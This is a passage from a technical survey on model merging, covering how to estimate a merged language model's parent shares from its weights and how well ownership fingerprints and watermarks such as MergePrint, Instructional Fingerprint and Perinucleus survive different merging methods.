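The first weight gives $\alpha_A = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6$, and the third gives $\alpha_B = 0.08/0.20 = 0.4$. The base model's share is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. B's larger change from the base model no longer distorts the result, because the regression measures each parent's contribution in units of its own task vector.

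The inspector can also add C, the fine-tune that had no part in the merge. C's task vector is (0, 0.05, 0), and the merge's second weight did not change, so C's share is exactly zero. C had scored higher than both true parents on cosine similarity.

The calculation works without the base model if the parents' shares sum to one. Subtracting A from the merged weights, instead of the base model, gives (−0.04, 0, 0.08), which is 0.4 times the difference between B and A. If the shares do not sum to one, the regression must include the base model.

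The toy task vectors are exactly perpendicular because each parent changed a different weight. Real task vectors are nearly perpendicular. In 1,542 comparisons between fine-tunes within 16 families of language models, Li and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.0006 between task vectors. The highest median for any family was 0.011. Different training data evidently pushes models in largely unrelated directions, and unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions.

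There are exceptions. BgGPT and MamayLM, two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B from the same institute, had a cosine of 0.58. Three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from three different uploaders, had cosines of at least 0.9999 and are effectively the same model. If two task vectors of equal length have a cosine of $\rho$, the error in each estimated share grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.01 makes no practical difference to the error, a correlation of 0.58 adds about a quarter, and one of 0.9999 multiplies it by more than 70. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, prints a warning when the correlation exceeds 0.95.

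The sum-to-one constraint makes the calculation more stable. It also makes clear that the precision depends on how far the parents moved from the base model and whether they moved in different directions. But Bin Adil and Aamir go a little too far in calling it "the whole trick". Subtracting the base model adds no information, and with exact arithmetic a direct regression that included the base would give nearly the same shares.

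### Why a sample of the weights is enough

If a merge is a weighted sum at every position in a matrix, it is also a weighted sum at any selection of positions, as long as the inspector reads the same positions from every model. modelDNA chooses the positions with a pseudorandom generator whose seed depends only on the type of matrix, its layer and a fixed number, so it always reads identical positions from two models of the same shape.

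The sample contains about half a million values for each type of matrix, such as the attention queries. Hugging Face lets software request part of a file, so for a 7B model the tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB download, which takes about two minutes. The stored fingerprint is about 1.5 MB. An inspector who already has the candidates' fingerprints needs to read only the suspect model.

Half a million values is plenty for estimating a few shares. If the random error at each position is as large as a typical entry in a parent's task vector, and the errors are independent, the standard error of that parent's share is about $1/\sqrt{500{,}000}$, or 0.0014. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error unless the parents are very similar. Merging methods that don't follow the linear equation are a bigger concern.

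### Methods that are only roughly linear

SLERP causes the least trouble for this view because it nearly matches plain averaging when the parents come from one family. The difference between the two methods shrinks with the square of the angle between the parents' weights.

DARE's random deletions make the equation false at individual positions but don't alter the expected change, so the regression gives the right shares on average. The randomness goes into the residual, the part of the merge that the fitted mixture doesn't explain.

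Bin Adil and Aamir's argument that the same is true of TIES is less convincing. A change that only one parent made goes into a TIES merge at full strength. If an equal TIES merge of the toy parents keeps both of their changes after trimming, the result is (1.10, −0.50, 0.40), and the regression gives shares of 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the base model. These shares correctly describe the weights but do not match the equal shares in the recipe. With heavier trimming, the fitted shares would also depend on how much of each task vector survived. An inspector can still learn from them which models went in. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test their tool on a plain TIES merge.

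Some methods use different shares in different parts of the model. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes techniques that learn a separate coefficient for each layer or module. In principle, the inspector can handle this by running a separate regression for each layer and each type of matrix. modelDNA does this, although it rejects merges that have changed the number of layers.

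### Telling a merge from an ordinary fine-tune

The regression returns shares for any list of candidates, even if the suspect is not a merge. A good fit proves little, since almost any mixture of family members has a cosine above 0.99 with the suspect. modelDNA therefore measures how much better the best mixture fits than the best single candidate:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{residual of the best mixture}}{\text{residual of the best single candidate}}$$

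Bin Adil and Aamir call this the residual shrink. An exact merge scores close to 1, because the mixture explains everything that a single parent leaves unexplained. A merge that someone later fine-tuned scores about 0.4. The difficult case is an unmerged fine-tune from the same family as the candidates, which scores about 0.25. modelDNA calls a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30. Below that, it still prints the shares but labels the result ambiguous or single-parent.

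The gap between 0.25 and 0.30 is narrow, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not report how widely the scores of unmerged fine-tunes vary. They attribute the 0.25 to chance improvements in fit, but the same number follows from geometry if the tool measures residuals as squared distances, as least squares does. If three unmerged fine-tunes have each moved one unit from the base model, in directions at right angles to one another, the squared distance between any two is 2. The squared distance from one of them to the midpoint of the other two is 1.5, so fitting it as a mixture of those two reduces the residual by 25%.

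A longer list of candidates would make this worse. With three unrelated siblings on the list, the squared distance to their average is 1.33 and the gain is 0.33, which exceeds the 0.30 threshold and would lead to a false report of a merge. An inspector who uses this threshold should therefore include the base model in the list. Its squared distance is only 1, and no mixture of the siblings is closer, so this should prevent the error.

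### Two merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges whose builders had published the full recipe. The first was NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, in which the shares change from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and MLP matrices.

Fitting each layer separately recovered both curves. For the attention matrices, the correlation between the estimated and published shares was 0.999, and the largest error in any layer was 0.048. For the MLP matrices, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and so their shares cannot be determined from the weights. The gain was 0.78, so the tool correctly classified the model as a merge.

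modelDNA also separately fits the normalization weights, a small set of scaling factors in each layer, as a check. It flagged that these did not follow the same pattern as the large matrices, a difference the curves would have hidden. NeuralPipe's builder had merged the normalization weights at a constant 50/50.

The overall shares are more misleading. A single fit to the whole model gave 0.644 and 0.356, yet both published curves average about 0.5 across the layers. The estimate differs because least squares gives more weight to the matrices in which the parents differ most. Someone who saw only the overall shares could conclude that one parent contributed nearly twice as much as the other, when the recipe weighted them about equally on average.

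Monarch-7B was a harder test because its builder used DARE and TIES, and because the task vectors of two of its three parents had a correlation of 0.987.

| Model | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Base model | 0 | −0.01 |

The largest error was 0.011. Errors of this size are unsurprising, because a correlation of 0.987 multiplies the error in the two similar parents' shares by about six, which would raise the 0.0014 estimated above to about 0.009. Estimates from different types of matrix agreed to within 0.01.

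Despite these accurate shares, modelDNA labelled Monarch ambiguous because the gain was only 0.219, meaning that the best mixture still left 78% of the residual from the best single parent. No mixture of the original parents can reproduce DARE's random deletions, so their effect stays in the residual whichever candidates the inspector chooses. The similarity between two of the parents probably lowered the gain further, since either one can replace most of the other.

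The hedge is sensible because an ordinary fine-tune that had never been merged could score 0.25, higher than Monarch did, so a threshold low enough to catch Monarch would also produce false reports of merging. Someone who already has other evidence that the model is a merge of these parents can use the shares as they stand. Without such evidence, the gain is too low to show that the model was merged at all.

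Bin Adil and Aamir suggest improving the test by checking whether a residual comes from DARE or from later fine-tuning. The residual from DARE should contain more extreme values than the one from fine-tuning, and it should correlate with the parents' changes at each position. The tool does not yet include this check.

### How much testing the method has had

There is more evidence that weights reveal which models are related than that they reveal each parent's share, though modelDNA's own benchmark is small, with 15 models from six families. Bin Adil and Aamir took the correct answers from the developers' documentation rather than the parent field on Hugging Face, because the tool is meant to check that field. They left two models out of the scoring, one with a changed number of layers and one stored in a compressed format that the tool could not fully read.

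To produce a verdict, modelDNA combines four kinds of evidence into a probability:

- how widely the values in each matrix vary from layer to layer
- the normalization weights and biases
- the cosine between the sampled weights
- the largest singular values of selected matrices

It reports a match for scores of 0.90 or above and treats scores from 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive. The lowest score for a true pair was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660.

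A perfect score on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a tool that misses up to 21% of related pairs and wrongly matches up to 2.8% of unrelated ones. These limits assume that the pairs are independent, but the pairs reuse the same models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Only one of the 13 related models, AlphaMonarch, had any merging in its documented history.

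Other benchmarks are larger but contain few merges or none. The benchmark that Ritch used has 60 related pairs, ten each of fine-tunes, models trained by reinforcement learning, continued pretraining, pruned models, mixtures of experts and multimodal models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs and found that every weight test they tried gave high scores to models with a shared base. That supports the general principle, since a same-family merge shares its parents' base model. Wang and colleagues included several kinds of merging, but their whole dataset has only 55 pairs.

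The published evidence that shares can be recovered comes mainly from NeuralPipe and Monarch. Both are 7B models from the Mistral family, and in both cases Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool the correct parents. This is too little testing, but that weakens some claims more than others. A few examples are enough to show that the method works on an exact or nearly exact weighted average, because the algebra guarantees it, but not to show how large the errors are after TIES, later fine-tuning or compression, or how often the tool would report a merge that never happened.

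A convincing benchmark would be cheap to build, because researchers can make the merges themselves and would then know every share exactly. At the price Spheron reported for a 70B merge, a 7B merge costs about 15 cents in computing time, so 500 would cost around $75, plus storage. The benchmark would need:

- merges made with each common method, from several families and with different numbers of parents, including some that the researchers fine-tune or compress afterwards
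- shares ranging from dominant to very small
- at least 300 models that are not merges, mostly fine-tunes from the same families as the candidates, since even zero false reports among 300 would only show that the rate is probably below 1%
- candidate lists that include plausible wrong models and sometimes omit a true parent
- public merges by other people, with every parent and share on record

Existing datasets do not always include the last item. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), for example, keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge so that its lineage counts include each merge at most once. This is reasonable for counting lines of descent, but it discards the information needed to check a decomposition.

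The researchers should also set the threshold for calling a model a merge on one group of models and test it on another. They should report errors in the estimated shares separately from false reports of merging, because Monarch shows that a tool can get the shares right and still be unable to tell whether a model is a merge.

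## The view that merging erases identifying marks

Solving for shares requires the merged model's weights, which the owner of a parent model often can't get. If a company runs the merged model behind a paid service, the owner can only send it questions and read the answers. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) treat this as normal in *MERGEPRINT*, since someone who has taken a model without permission is unlikely to publish its weights. The owner then depends on an injected fingerprint, a response the parent learned to give to a secret input. According to the view that merging erases identifying marks, averaging weakens this response until it stops appearing, while the merged model keeps the abilities it took from the parent.

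Erasing a mark in this way takes no more effort than any other merge. The person merging doesn't have to know the secret input, or even that the model carries a mark. The other parent can be any fine-tune from the same family, or the public base model.

### Why a mark disappears suddenly

The mark is a small part of the marked parent's task vector. If training for a skill changed the weights by $s$ and planting the mark changed them by $m$, a merge in which that parent has share $\alpha$ contains $\alpha s + \alpha m$. Averaging therefore shrinks the skill and the mark by the same factor, but the mark fades more in the model's answers. The weakened skill can still solve many of the same problems, often with help from the other parent, whereas the mark shows only if the model produces one odd phrase that the other parent never learned.

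A language model gives every possible next word a score, then picks the highest or samples with a strong preference for high scores. Let $g$ be the score of the secret answer's first word minus that of the best ordinary alternative. As a rough approximation, $g$ rises in a straight line with the share:

$$g(\alpha) = -c + \alpha(c + d)$$

Here $c$ is how far the secret answer trails in a model without the mark, and $d$ is how far it leads in the marked parent. The two words tie at

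$$\alpha^* = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

A model that always picks the highest score gives the secret answer at any share above $\alpha^*$ and never below it. If $c$ is 10 and $d$ is 8, the threshold is 0.56. A model that samples between the two words gives the secret one with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is 93% at a share of 0.7, 27% at 0.5, 6% at 0.4 and 1% at 0.3. Real networks are more complicated, and each secret input has its own threshold, so the average across inputs falls less steeply. A regression on the weights has no such threshold, and its estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the share does.

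In *EditMF*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of this dilution. They merged each marked model with an unmarked copy of itself, so only the strength of the mark changed. Their scheme edits a few layers so that the model names a chosen protagonist for an invented novel by an invented author. Across six Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, the average success rate was 100% before merging, 86.67% when the marked model's share of the merge was 0.9, and 0% when it was 0.5.

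Studies with smaller steps between shares locate the drop more precisely. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give a fixed reply when a request combined Shakespearean style with certain word choices. On Llama 3, the success rate under task arithmetic fell from 87% at a share of 0.5 to 1% at 0.4. *FORGETMARK* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a model forget its answers to 100 questions and used those gaps as the mark. On Mistral 7B, the success rate fell from 89% at a share of 0.3 to 11% at 0.2.

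### The first study of marks in merges

Cong and colleagues were the first to test whether marks survive merging. They marked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and merged it with an unmarked mathematics model, WizardMath-7B. Both are fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B. They used four methods (task arithmetic, TIES, and each of these with DARE) and varied the marked model's share from 0.1 to 0.9 in nine steps, making 36 merges for each mark. The two models' shares added up to one, so task arithmetic was a weighted average of the models' parameters.

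They also checked whether each merge was useful by testing it on 50 forbidden questions and 50 school mathematics problems. A merge passed if it kept at least 70% of the better parent's score on both. They based their conclusions about whether marks survive merging only on the merges that passed.

One mark was a quantization watermark. The owner adjusts the full-precision weights so that the model answers every prompt with "You have activated the watermark", but keeps each weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same 8-bit number. The 8-bit model therefore behaves normally. Before merging, 98% of 200 test prompts produced the phrase. Under task arithmetic, the rate was zero at every share up to 0.6, then 2.5% at 0.7, 43.5% at 0.8 and 91.8% at 0.9.

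DARE combined with TIES gave much higher rates, but mostly in broken models. At equal shares, the phrase appeared in 98.5% of answers, but the merge solved only 6% of the mathematics problems. Six of the 36 merges passed the quality test, and their highest watermark rate was 22.5%. Because this was below the 50% they required, Cong and colleagues concluded that the watermark does not survive.

That cutoff is too strict for an owner trying to prove descent. A rate of 22.5% means that 45 answers contained a sentence the unmarked chat model never produced. Even a few such answers would be hard to explain by chance. The watermark became unreliable, and in one of the six merges it disappeared completely.

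The other mark was Instructional Fingerprint, which Cong and colleagues tested with eight secret prompts. It did much better, although the result depended heavily on the merging method:

| Share of the marked parent | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Cong and colleagues concluded that fingerprints survive merging, since every merge that passed the quality test scored 1.000. They added that removing the fingerprint would seriously reduce performance.

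Their own results support this only for some methods. Only four merges with shares up to 0.8 passed, all made with TIES or with DARE and TIES combined. No task arithmetic merge in that range passed, though the one at 0.7 fell short by a single mathematics problem. The merges that lost the fingerprint completely had also lost the chat model's main contribution, its refusal of forbidden questions. They refused at most 24% of them, about as many as WizardMath does alone. Because these merges kept so little of the chat model, its owner might not mind being unable to trace them.

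### Why two studies of one fingerprint disagree

Yamabe and colleagues used the same fingerprint, fine-tunes and toolkit, and reported that the fingerprint nearly disappeared when the model carrying it made up 50% or less of the merge. The results conflict mostly because the two teams fingerprinted different parents. In their main experiment, Yamabe and colleagues put the fingerprint in WizardMath, whereas Cong and colleagues had put it in the chat model. At equal shares, the fingerprint in WizardMath scored 8% under task arithmetic and 0% under TIES.

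In an appendix, Yamabe and colleagues marked the chat model instead. Under TIES, the fingerprint scored 99% at shares of 0.3 and 0.5, almost the same as in the earlier study. They suggest that a mark lasts longer in a parent whose abilities survive merging well. This fits Cong and colleagues' results with unmarked models, where a TIES merge with only a 10% share of the chat model refused 60% of the forbidden questions, compared with 12% under task arithmetic.

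Many marks score about the same under TIES at every parent share, probably because TIES adds a change at full strength if it survives trimming in only one parent. A mark can therefore survive at a tiny share if its changes are large, or vanish at a high share if they are small.

The studies still disagree under task arithmetic. When the chat model carried the fingerprint and the models were merged in equal shares, Cong and colleagues found a 75% success rate and Yamabe and colleagues found 15%. Part of the gap may come from scoring. Cong and colleagues counted any answer that contained the secret phrase, while Yamabe and colleagues sampled answers and counted only those that began with it. The 75% figure is also imprecise because it comes from six successes in eight prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 97%. But 15% is well below that range, so the small number of prompts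 is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in how each team trained the fingerprint could explain the rest.

The WizardMath experiment is also the best evidence for this view. Before merging, the marked model solved 37.8% of problems on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The equal task arithmetic merge solved 38%, and its fingerprint scored 8%. When the marked model's share was reduced to 30%, the merge still solved 35%, compared with about 22% for the chat model alone, and the fingerprint scored zero. Someone could therefore take most of the mathematical ability without the mark, contrary to what Cong and colleagues had concluded.

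Later studies widened the disagreement. *CTCC* (2025) describes a new fingerprint and compares it with older ones in merges of Llama 2 7B and WizardMath. The table below gives success rates only for Instructional Fingerprint, all at a share of 0.5. "Adapter" means that the team trained the fingerprint as a small add-on, and "full" means that training could change every weight.

| Study | Marked parent | Training | Weighted average | TIES |
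|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full | 75% | 100% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full | 15% | 99% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | WizardMath-7B | Full | 8% | 0% |
| *CTCC* | Llama 2 7B | Adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues (ForgetMark) | Mistral 7B | Adapter | 87.5% | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Six models, averaged | Adapter | 1.67% | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Six models, averaged | Full | 100% | Not tested |

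Results for one scheme at one share thus range from 0% to 100%. The last two rows are the most informative, since the same team used the same models and changed only how it trained the mark. Full training probably gives the secret answer a larger lead (a higher $d$), which lowers the threshold. But the training method can't explain all the variation, because the adapter version did well on Mistral. Even on Llama 2 7B, two adapter versions at a share of 0.9 scored 100% in *CTCC* and 0% in *EditMF*. A published success rate for a named fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of how another team's copy of it will behave.

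### Which marks last longer

HashChain, also called Chain&Hash, uses ordinary questions as secret inputs and a cryptographic hash to assign each one an unrelated word as its answer. Under TIES, it scored 0% at almost every share of the marked parent. Under task arithmetic, it still scored 80% at equal shares and 60% when the marked parent had a 40% share. The text of *CTCC* describes HashChain as ineffective even when the marked parent has an 80% share, but that is true only under TIES.

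The mark was weaker on Mistral. In the DNF experiments, Xu and colleagues found that it had largely disappeared by a share of 0.5 under task arithmetic and 0.6 under TIES. In the ForgetMark sweep, its score under task arithmetic fell from 70% at a share of 0.7 to 10% at 0.6, and under TIES it never exceeded 10%.

Instructional Fingerprint did better than HashChain in both sets of Mistral experiments. Its secret inputs are scrambled strings of rare words and symbols, which the DNF paper says are less related to the model's normal behaviour. Both parents already give the same confident answer to an ordinary question, so $c$ in the formula is large, but a meaningless string has no such competing answer. However, rare strings look suspicious, and a service can filter them out before they reach the model.

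The advantage of rare inputs did not carry over to Llama 2 in *CTCC*. At equal shares under task arithmetic, Instructional Fingerprint scored 0% and HashChain scored 80%. The advantage has therefore been seen on only one base model and should not be assumed for others.

Marks that a model learns as a general pattern have survived merging better than marks stored as a few memorized pairs. The CTCC fingerprint responds when a user contradicts an earlier message, for example by saying "I don't like drinking water" and later claiming to have drunk three bottles. The model learns this from 2,000 dialogues, half of them ordinary conversations. Under task arithmetic, the mark scored 98% when the parents had equal shares, 67% when the marked parent's share was 40%, and 7% when it was 30%. Under TIES, it scored at least 96% even at a 10% share. *KinGuard* (2026) stores its mark as a body of learned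 knowledge and reports success near 100% in merges of Llama 2 7B with WizardMath, while Instructional Fingerprint and Chain&Hash quickly disappeared.

Storing the mark as knowledge is not enough for it to survive merging. *EditMF* also uses facts, about invented novels, and these had disappeared by a 50% share. Survival may depend on how much the training changes the model. EditMF barely changed average performance on ten benchmarks, from 58.58% to 58.57%. The most durable fingerprint that Wu and colleagues compared was a fully trained version of ImF, which hides the mark in natural-looking questions and answers. It still worked 18% of the time at a 10% share, but it reduced average performance to 49.90%.

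*CTCC* shows a similar trade-off. Full training raised its success rate at a share of 0.3 from 7% to 81%, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 0.541 to 0.505. However, a fingerprint that harms the model doesn't always survive merging. In the *EditMF* tests, the adapter version of Instructional Fingerprint lowered the model's performance by about five points and still failed at equal shares.

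ForgetMark's results must be read differently because its test counts a success when the model fails to give the original answer, so a merge that had become worse at answering questions would also score well. This probably didn't inflate the results under task arithmetic, since the merge scored only 2% at a 10% share, meaning it gave nearly all the original answers. Under TIES, the score was 100% at every share, so general damage is harder to rule out.

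### What a missing mark leaves open

When a planted mark fails to appear in a merged model's answers, that does not show whether the weights still contain evidence of ancestry. When Cong and colleagues' fingerprint scored zero at a 30% share under task arithmetic, the merged model still contained 30% of the marked parent's task vector, including 30% of the mark. Someone with the weights and the right candidate parents could look for it by regression. Yamabe and colleagues accept that robust intrinsic fingerprints exist and object only that they require access to the model's internals. The view that merging erases marks therefore concerns the model's answers, and it is compatible with the view that a model's parents can be identified from its weights.

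Some intrinsic tests also need only a model's answers, and not all of them fail after merging. TRAP searches for a string of text that makes an unaltered model output a chosen four-digit number. In the WizardMath merges under task arithmetic, it worked every time at a share of 0.9 and never at 0.7 or below. ProFlingo searches for text that makes a model answer simple questions wrongly, and in *CTCC* it still worked 52% of the time at a 10% share. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 at every share in merges of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, while TRAP fell to chance.

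These successes may show only that the merge belongs to the right family. The parents in these merges were already related, so the special prompts might work on the other parent without any merging. Testing that parent alone would show whether the merge scores higher.

A mark with a low success rate can also be useful to an owner, who can query the model repeatedly. If a merged model gives the secret answer in 8% of sampled responses, 50 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing it at least once. One appearance can be strong evidence if unmarked models never give that answer. Yamabe and colleagues found no instance of their fingerprint in seven other models, and Xu and colleagues found no instance of DNF's in unrelated models. Repetition cannot help when the true rate is close to zero, as it was for several marks at shares of 0.3 and below.

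A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a model is independent. The fingerprint in WizardMath scored only 14% in a TIES merge where WizardMath had a 70% share. A detected mark doesn't show how large the marked parent's share was. In Cong and colleagues' TIES merges, the score was 1.000 whether that parent contributed 30% or 80%.

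## The view that marks must be trained to survive merging

Most marks that disappear in merges were trained to work only in the unmerged model. Training stopped once that model reliably gave the secret answer, even if the answer's lead over other answers was too small to survive dilution. On the view that marks must be trained to survive merging, owners can correct this fault. They cannot know which models someone will later merge with theirs, or in what proportions, but they can make a diluted copy of the model during training and keep adjusting the weights until the copy also gives the secret answer.

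Under the approximate threshold from the previous section, $c/(c+d)$, the secret answer wins at a share of 0.1 only if its lead in the marked parent, $d$, is more than nine times the gap by which it trails in an unmarked model, $c$. An owner can increase $d$ by training harder, or reduce $c$ by finding a secret input to which the answer is already fairly plausible. Yamabe and colleagues' fingerprint, MergePrint, does both.

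### How MergePrint works

The diluted copy is a mixture of the owner's model and the base model:

$$\tilde\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{owner}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Yamabe and colleagues call this the pseudo-merged model. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it contains only a tenth of the owner's task vector. The base model is a reasonable stand-in for the unknown partners because fine-tunes of one base model usually have nearly perpendicular task vectors, so a real partner's task vector is unlikely to point directly against the mark.

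The owner picks a word as the secret answer, such as "transformer", and then takes three steps:

1. Search for a secret input. The search starts from a random string of 32 tokens (words or word-pieces) and swaps one token at a time to make the answer more likely in the pseudo-merged model at $\alpha = 0.3$.
2. During the search, penalize any input that also draws the answer from the base model, and stop if the base model becomes too likely to give it.
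3. Fix the input and train the owner's weights until the pseudo-merged model at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the answer.

If $\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ when it should answer input $x$ with $y$, the first two steps look for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta(0.3); x, y) - 0.001\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{base}}; x, y)\big]$$

and the third looks for

$$\theta'_{\text{owner}} = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{owner}}} \mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta(0.1); x^*, y)$$

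Only a tenth of any change to the owner's weights reaches the diluted copy, so the owner's model has to change ten times as much as the copy does.

The second step guards against false ownership claims, because an input tuned this finely might get the same answer from models that never carried the mark. The search stops if the base model's loss falls below 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for a one-token answer. An owner who queries a suspect repeatedly could still get the answer by chance, and should compare the suspect's success rate with that of unmarked models. The seven unmarked models that Yamabe and colleagues tested never gave the answer.

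Finding a good input first also reduces how much the weights need to be adjusted. Across ten benchmarks, the marked WizardMath's scores differed from the original's by 0.15 points on average. The difference was 0.60 points when Yamabe and colleagues skipped the input search and 0.92 with Instructional Fingerprint. The procedure took under eight minutes on one processor. The choice of answer also matters. Single words worked every time in equal merges, ten-word sentences worked 66% of the time, and random strings of characters never worked.

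### Merges of two, three and seven models

Yamabe and colleagues compared MergePrint with Instructional Fingerprint and TRAP on the merges of WizardMath-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat described earlier. The table shows the success rates under task arithmetic, with the MergePrint merge's GSM8K score in the last column.

| WizardMath's share | MergePrint | Instructional Fingerprint | TRAP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
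| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 8% | 0% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42% |

The chat model alone solves about 22% of these problems, so WizardMath adds very little at a share of 0.1. Its mark still works every time at that share. MergePrint also scored 100% at every share under TIES. When the chat model carried the mark instead, the rate under task arithmetic was 86% at a share of 0.1 and 100% at 0.3 and above.

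The simulated dilution seems responsible. When Yamabe and colleagues trained the weights with a larger $\alpha$, the mark became vulnerable in merges where the marked model had a small share.

They then put one mark in WizardMath and a different one in the chat model, and merged both with the unmarked Vicuna-7B. Under task arithmetic, the success rates were:

| WizardMath's share | Chat model's share | Vicuna's share | WizardMath's mark | Chat model's mark |
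|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

Adding DARE changed none of these figures, and under TIES every rate was 100%. This is probably the most useful result for merges with several parents, since two owners who don't know of each other could each identify their own model in the same merge. One model can also hold several marks. Yamabe and colleagues put 20 in WizardMath, and 17 of them still worked at least 96% of the time after an equal merge with the chat model. The first mark survived the addition of the others, so adding a new mark is unlikely to overwrite an old one.

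The largest test added fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B one at a time, in equal shares, until the merge had seven parents and WizardMath's share was about 14%. The mark generally survived, but under TIES it disappeared when the last model, Swallow-7B, was added. Swallow's developers continued pretraining Llama 2 on Japanese text, so its changes were probably large and may have outweighed the mark in the sign vote. The simulation cannot train a mark to survive merging with a model like this, because the base model's task vector is zero and cannot oppose the mark's signs.

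A mark also failed under TIES on Mistral 7B. Yamabe and colleagues marked Abel-7B-002, a mathematics fine-tune, and merged it with the Japanese fine-tune Shisa-7B. Under task arithmetic the mark scored 75% at a share of 0.1 and 100% from 0.3 upwards. Under TIES it scored 100% at 0.1 and 0% at every higher share tested. They argue that these merges had lost Abel's mathematical ability, so nobody would have a reason to use Abel in them. This is a fair point at shares of 0.5 and above, where the merges solved at most 6% of the mathematics problems. But at 0.3 the merge still solved 20% of them and answered 70% of the Japanese questions correctly. Someone might well use that model, although Abel had probably contributed little to it.

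### Spreading the evidence over many marks

An owner who has to reveal a secret input to prove a claim may be able to use it only once, because services can then filter it out. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore insert thousands of marks. Their Perinucleus fingerprints use ordinary English openings as secret inputs. For each opening, the owner ranks the model's possible next words by probability, skips the top words that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. The chosen word is sensible but unusual, with an average probability of 1.4% before training. Because the model doesn't have to learn anything absurd, Nasery and colleagues could add 24,576 marks to Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of performance.

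Nasery and colleagues did not simulate merging during training, and fewer of their marks survive as the marked model's share of the merge falls. When they plainly averaged a model carrying 1,024 marks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95% of the marks survived at a share of 0.9, 86% at 0.7 and 61% at 0.5. SLERP gave almost the same figures. About 11% survived at a share of 0.2, and under 5% at 0.1. They concentrate on shares of 0.5 or more, arguing that smaller ones would hurt the merged model. WizardMath is a counterexample, since it kept most of its mathematical ability in a merge where its share was 0.3.

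Partial survival can still be strong evidence. If the owner chose each answer at random from $k$ words and kept the choice secret, an unrelated model should match at most one in $k$ on average. For $M$ marks and a claim that requires $m$ matches, with $m$ above $M/k$, the probability of a false claim is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With $k = 3$, chance accounts for at most about 341 matches out of 1,024. The equal merge produced about 626, and the bound on the probability of getting that many by chance is below $10^{-68}$. The merge at a share of 0.2 produced only about 108, so the formula can't rule out chance. But the bound is very cautious, because the owner skipped the unmarked model's most likely words when choosing the secret answers, so that model never ranks any of them first. An owner could still make a good case from 108 matches after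 checking that other unmarked fine-tunes give only a few.

A newer method called SimPrint combines many weak signals in a more organized way. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, encode an eight-character signature as 192 bits and assign each bit to an ordinary question with two acceptable answers. They edit the model to change its answer to about half the questions and leave the rest alone. The encoding groups the bits into 24 blocks and includes enough redundancy to recover the signature if

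$$2e + r \le 16$$

where $e$ is the number of wrong blocks and $r$ the number of unreadable ones. Up to eight blocks can therefore be wrong. Hong and colleagues recovered the full signature from every merge of three marked models, including those in which the marked model had only a 20% share. However, all of these merges used TIES, with or without DARE, so the results say little about plain averaging.

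SimPrint also requires the owner to register the signature and its key with a timestamping service before release. Otherwise someone could query a model and then choose a key that turns its answers into any signature they like.

### Watermarks in generated text

All these fingerprints appear only when someone asks the model the right question. A text watermark should appear in most of what a model writes, so an owner can also look for it in text that others publish. In the most common scheme, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. With the settings that Scharff and colleagues used, a quarter of the words are green, and the software adds 2.3 to each green word's score, which multiplies its odds by about ten. Anyone with the key can then count the green words, which make up about 25% of ordinary text and noticeably more of watermarked text.

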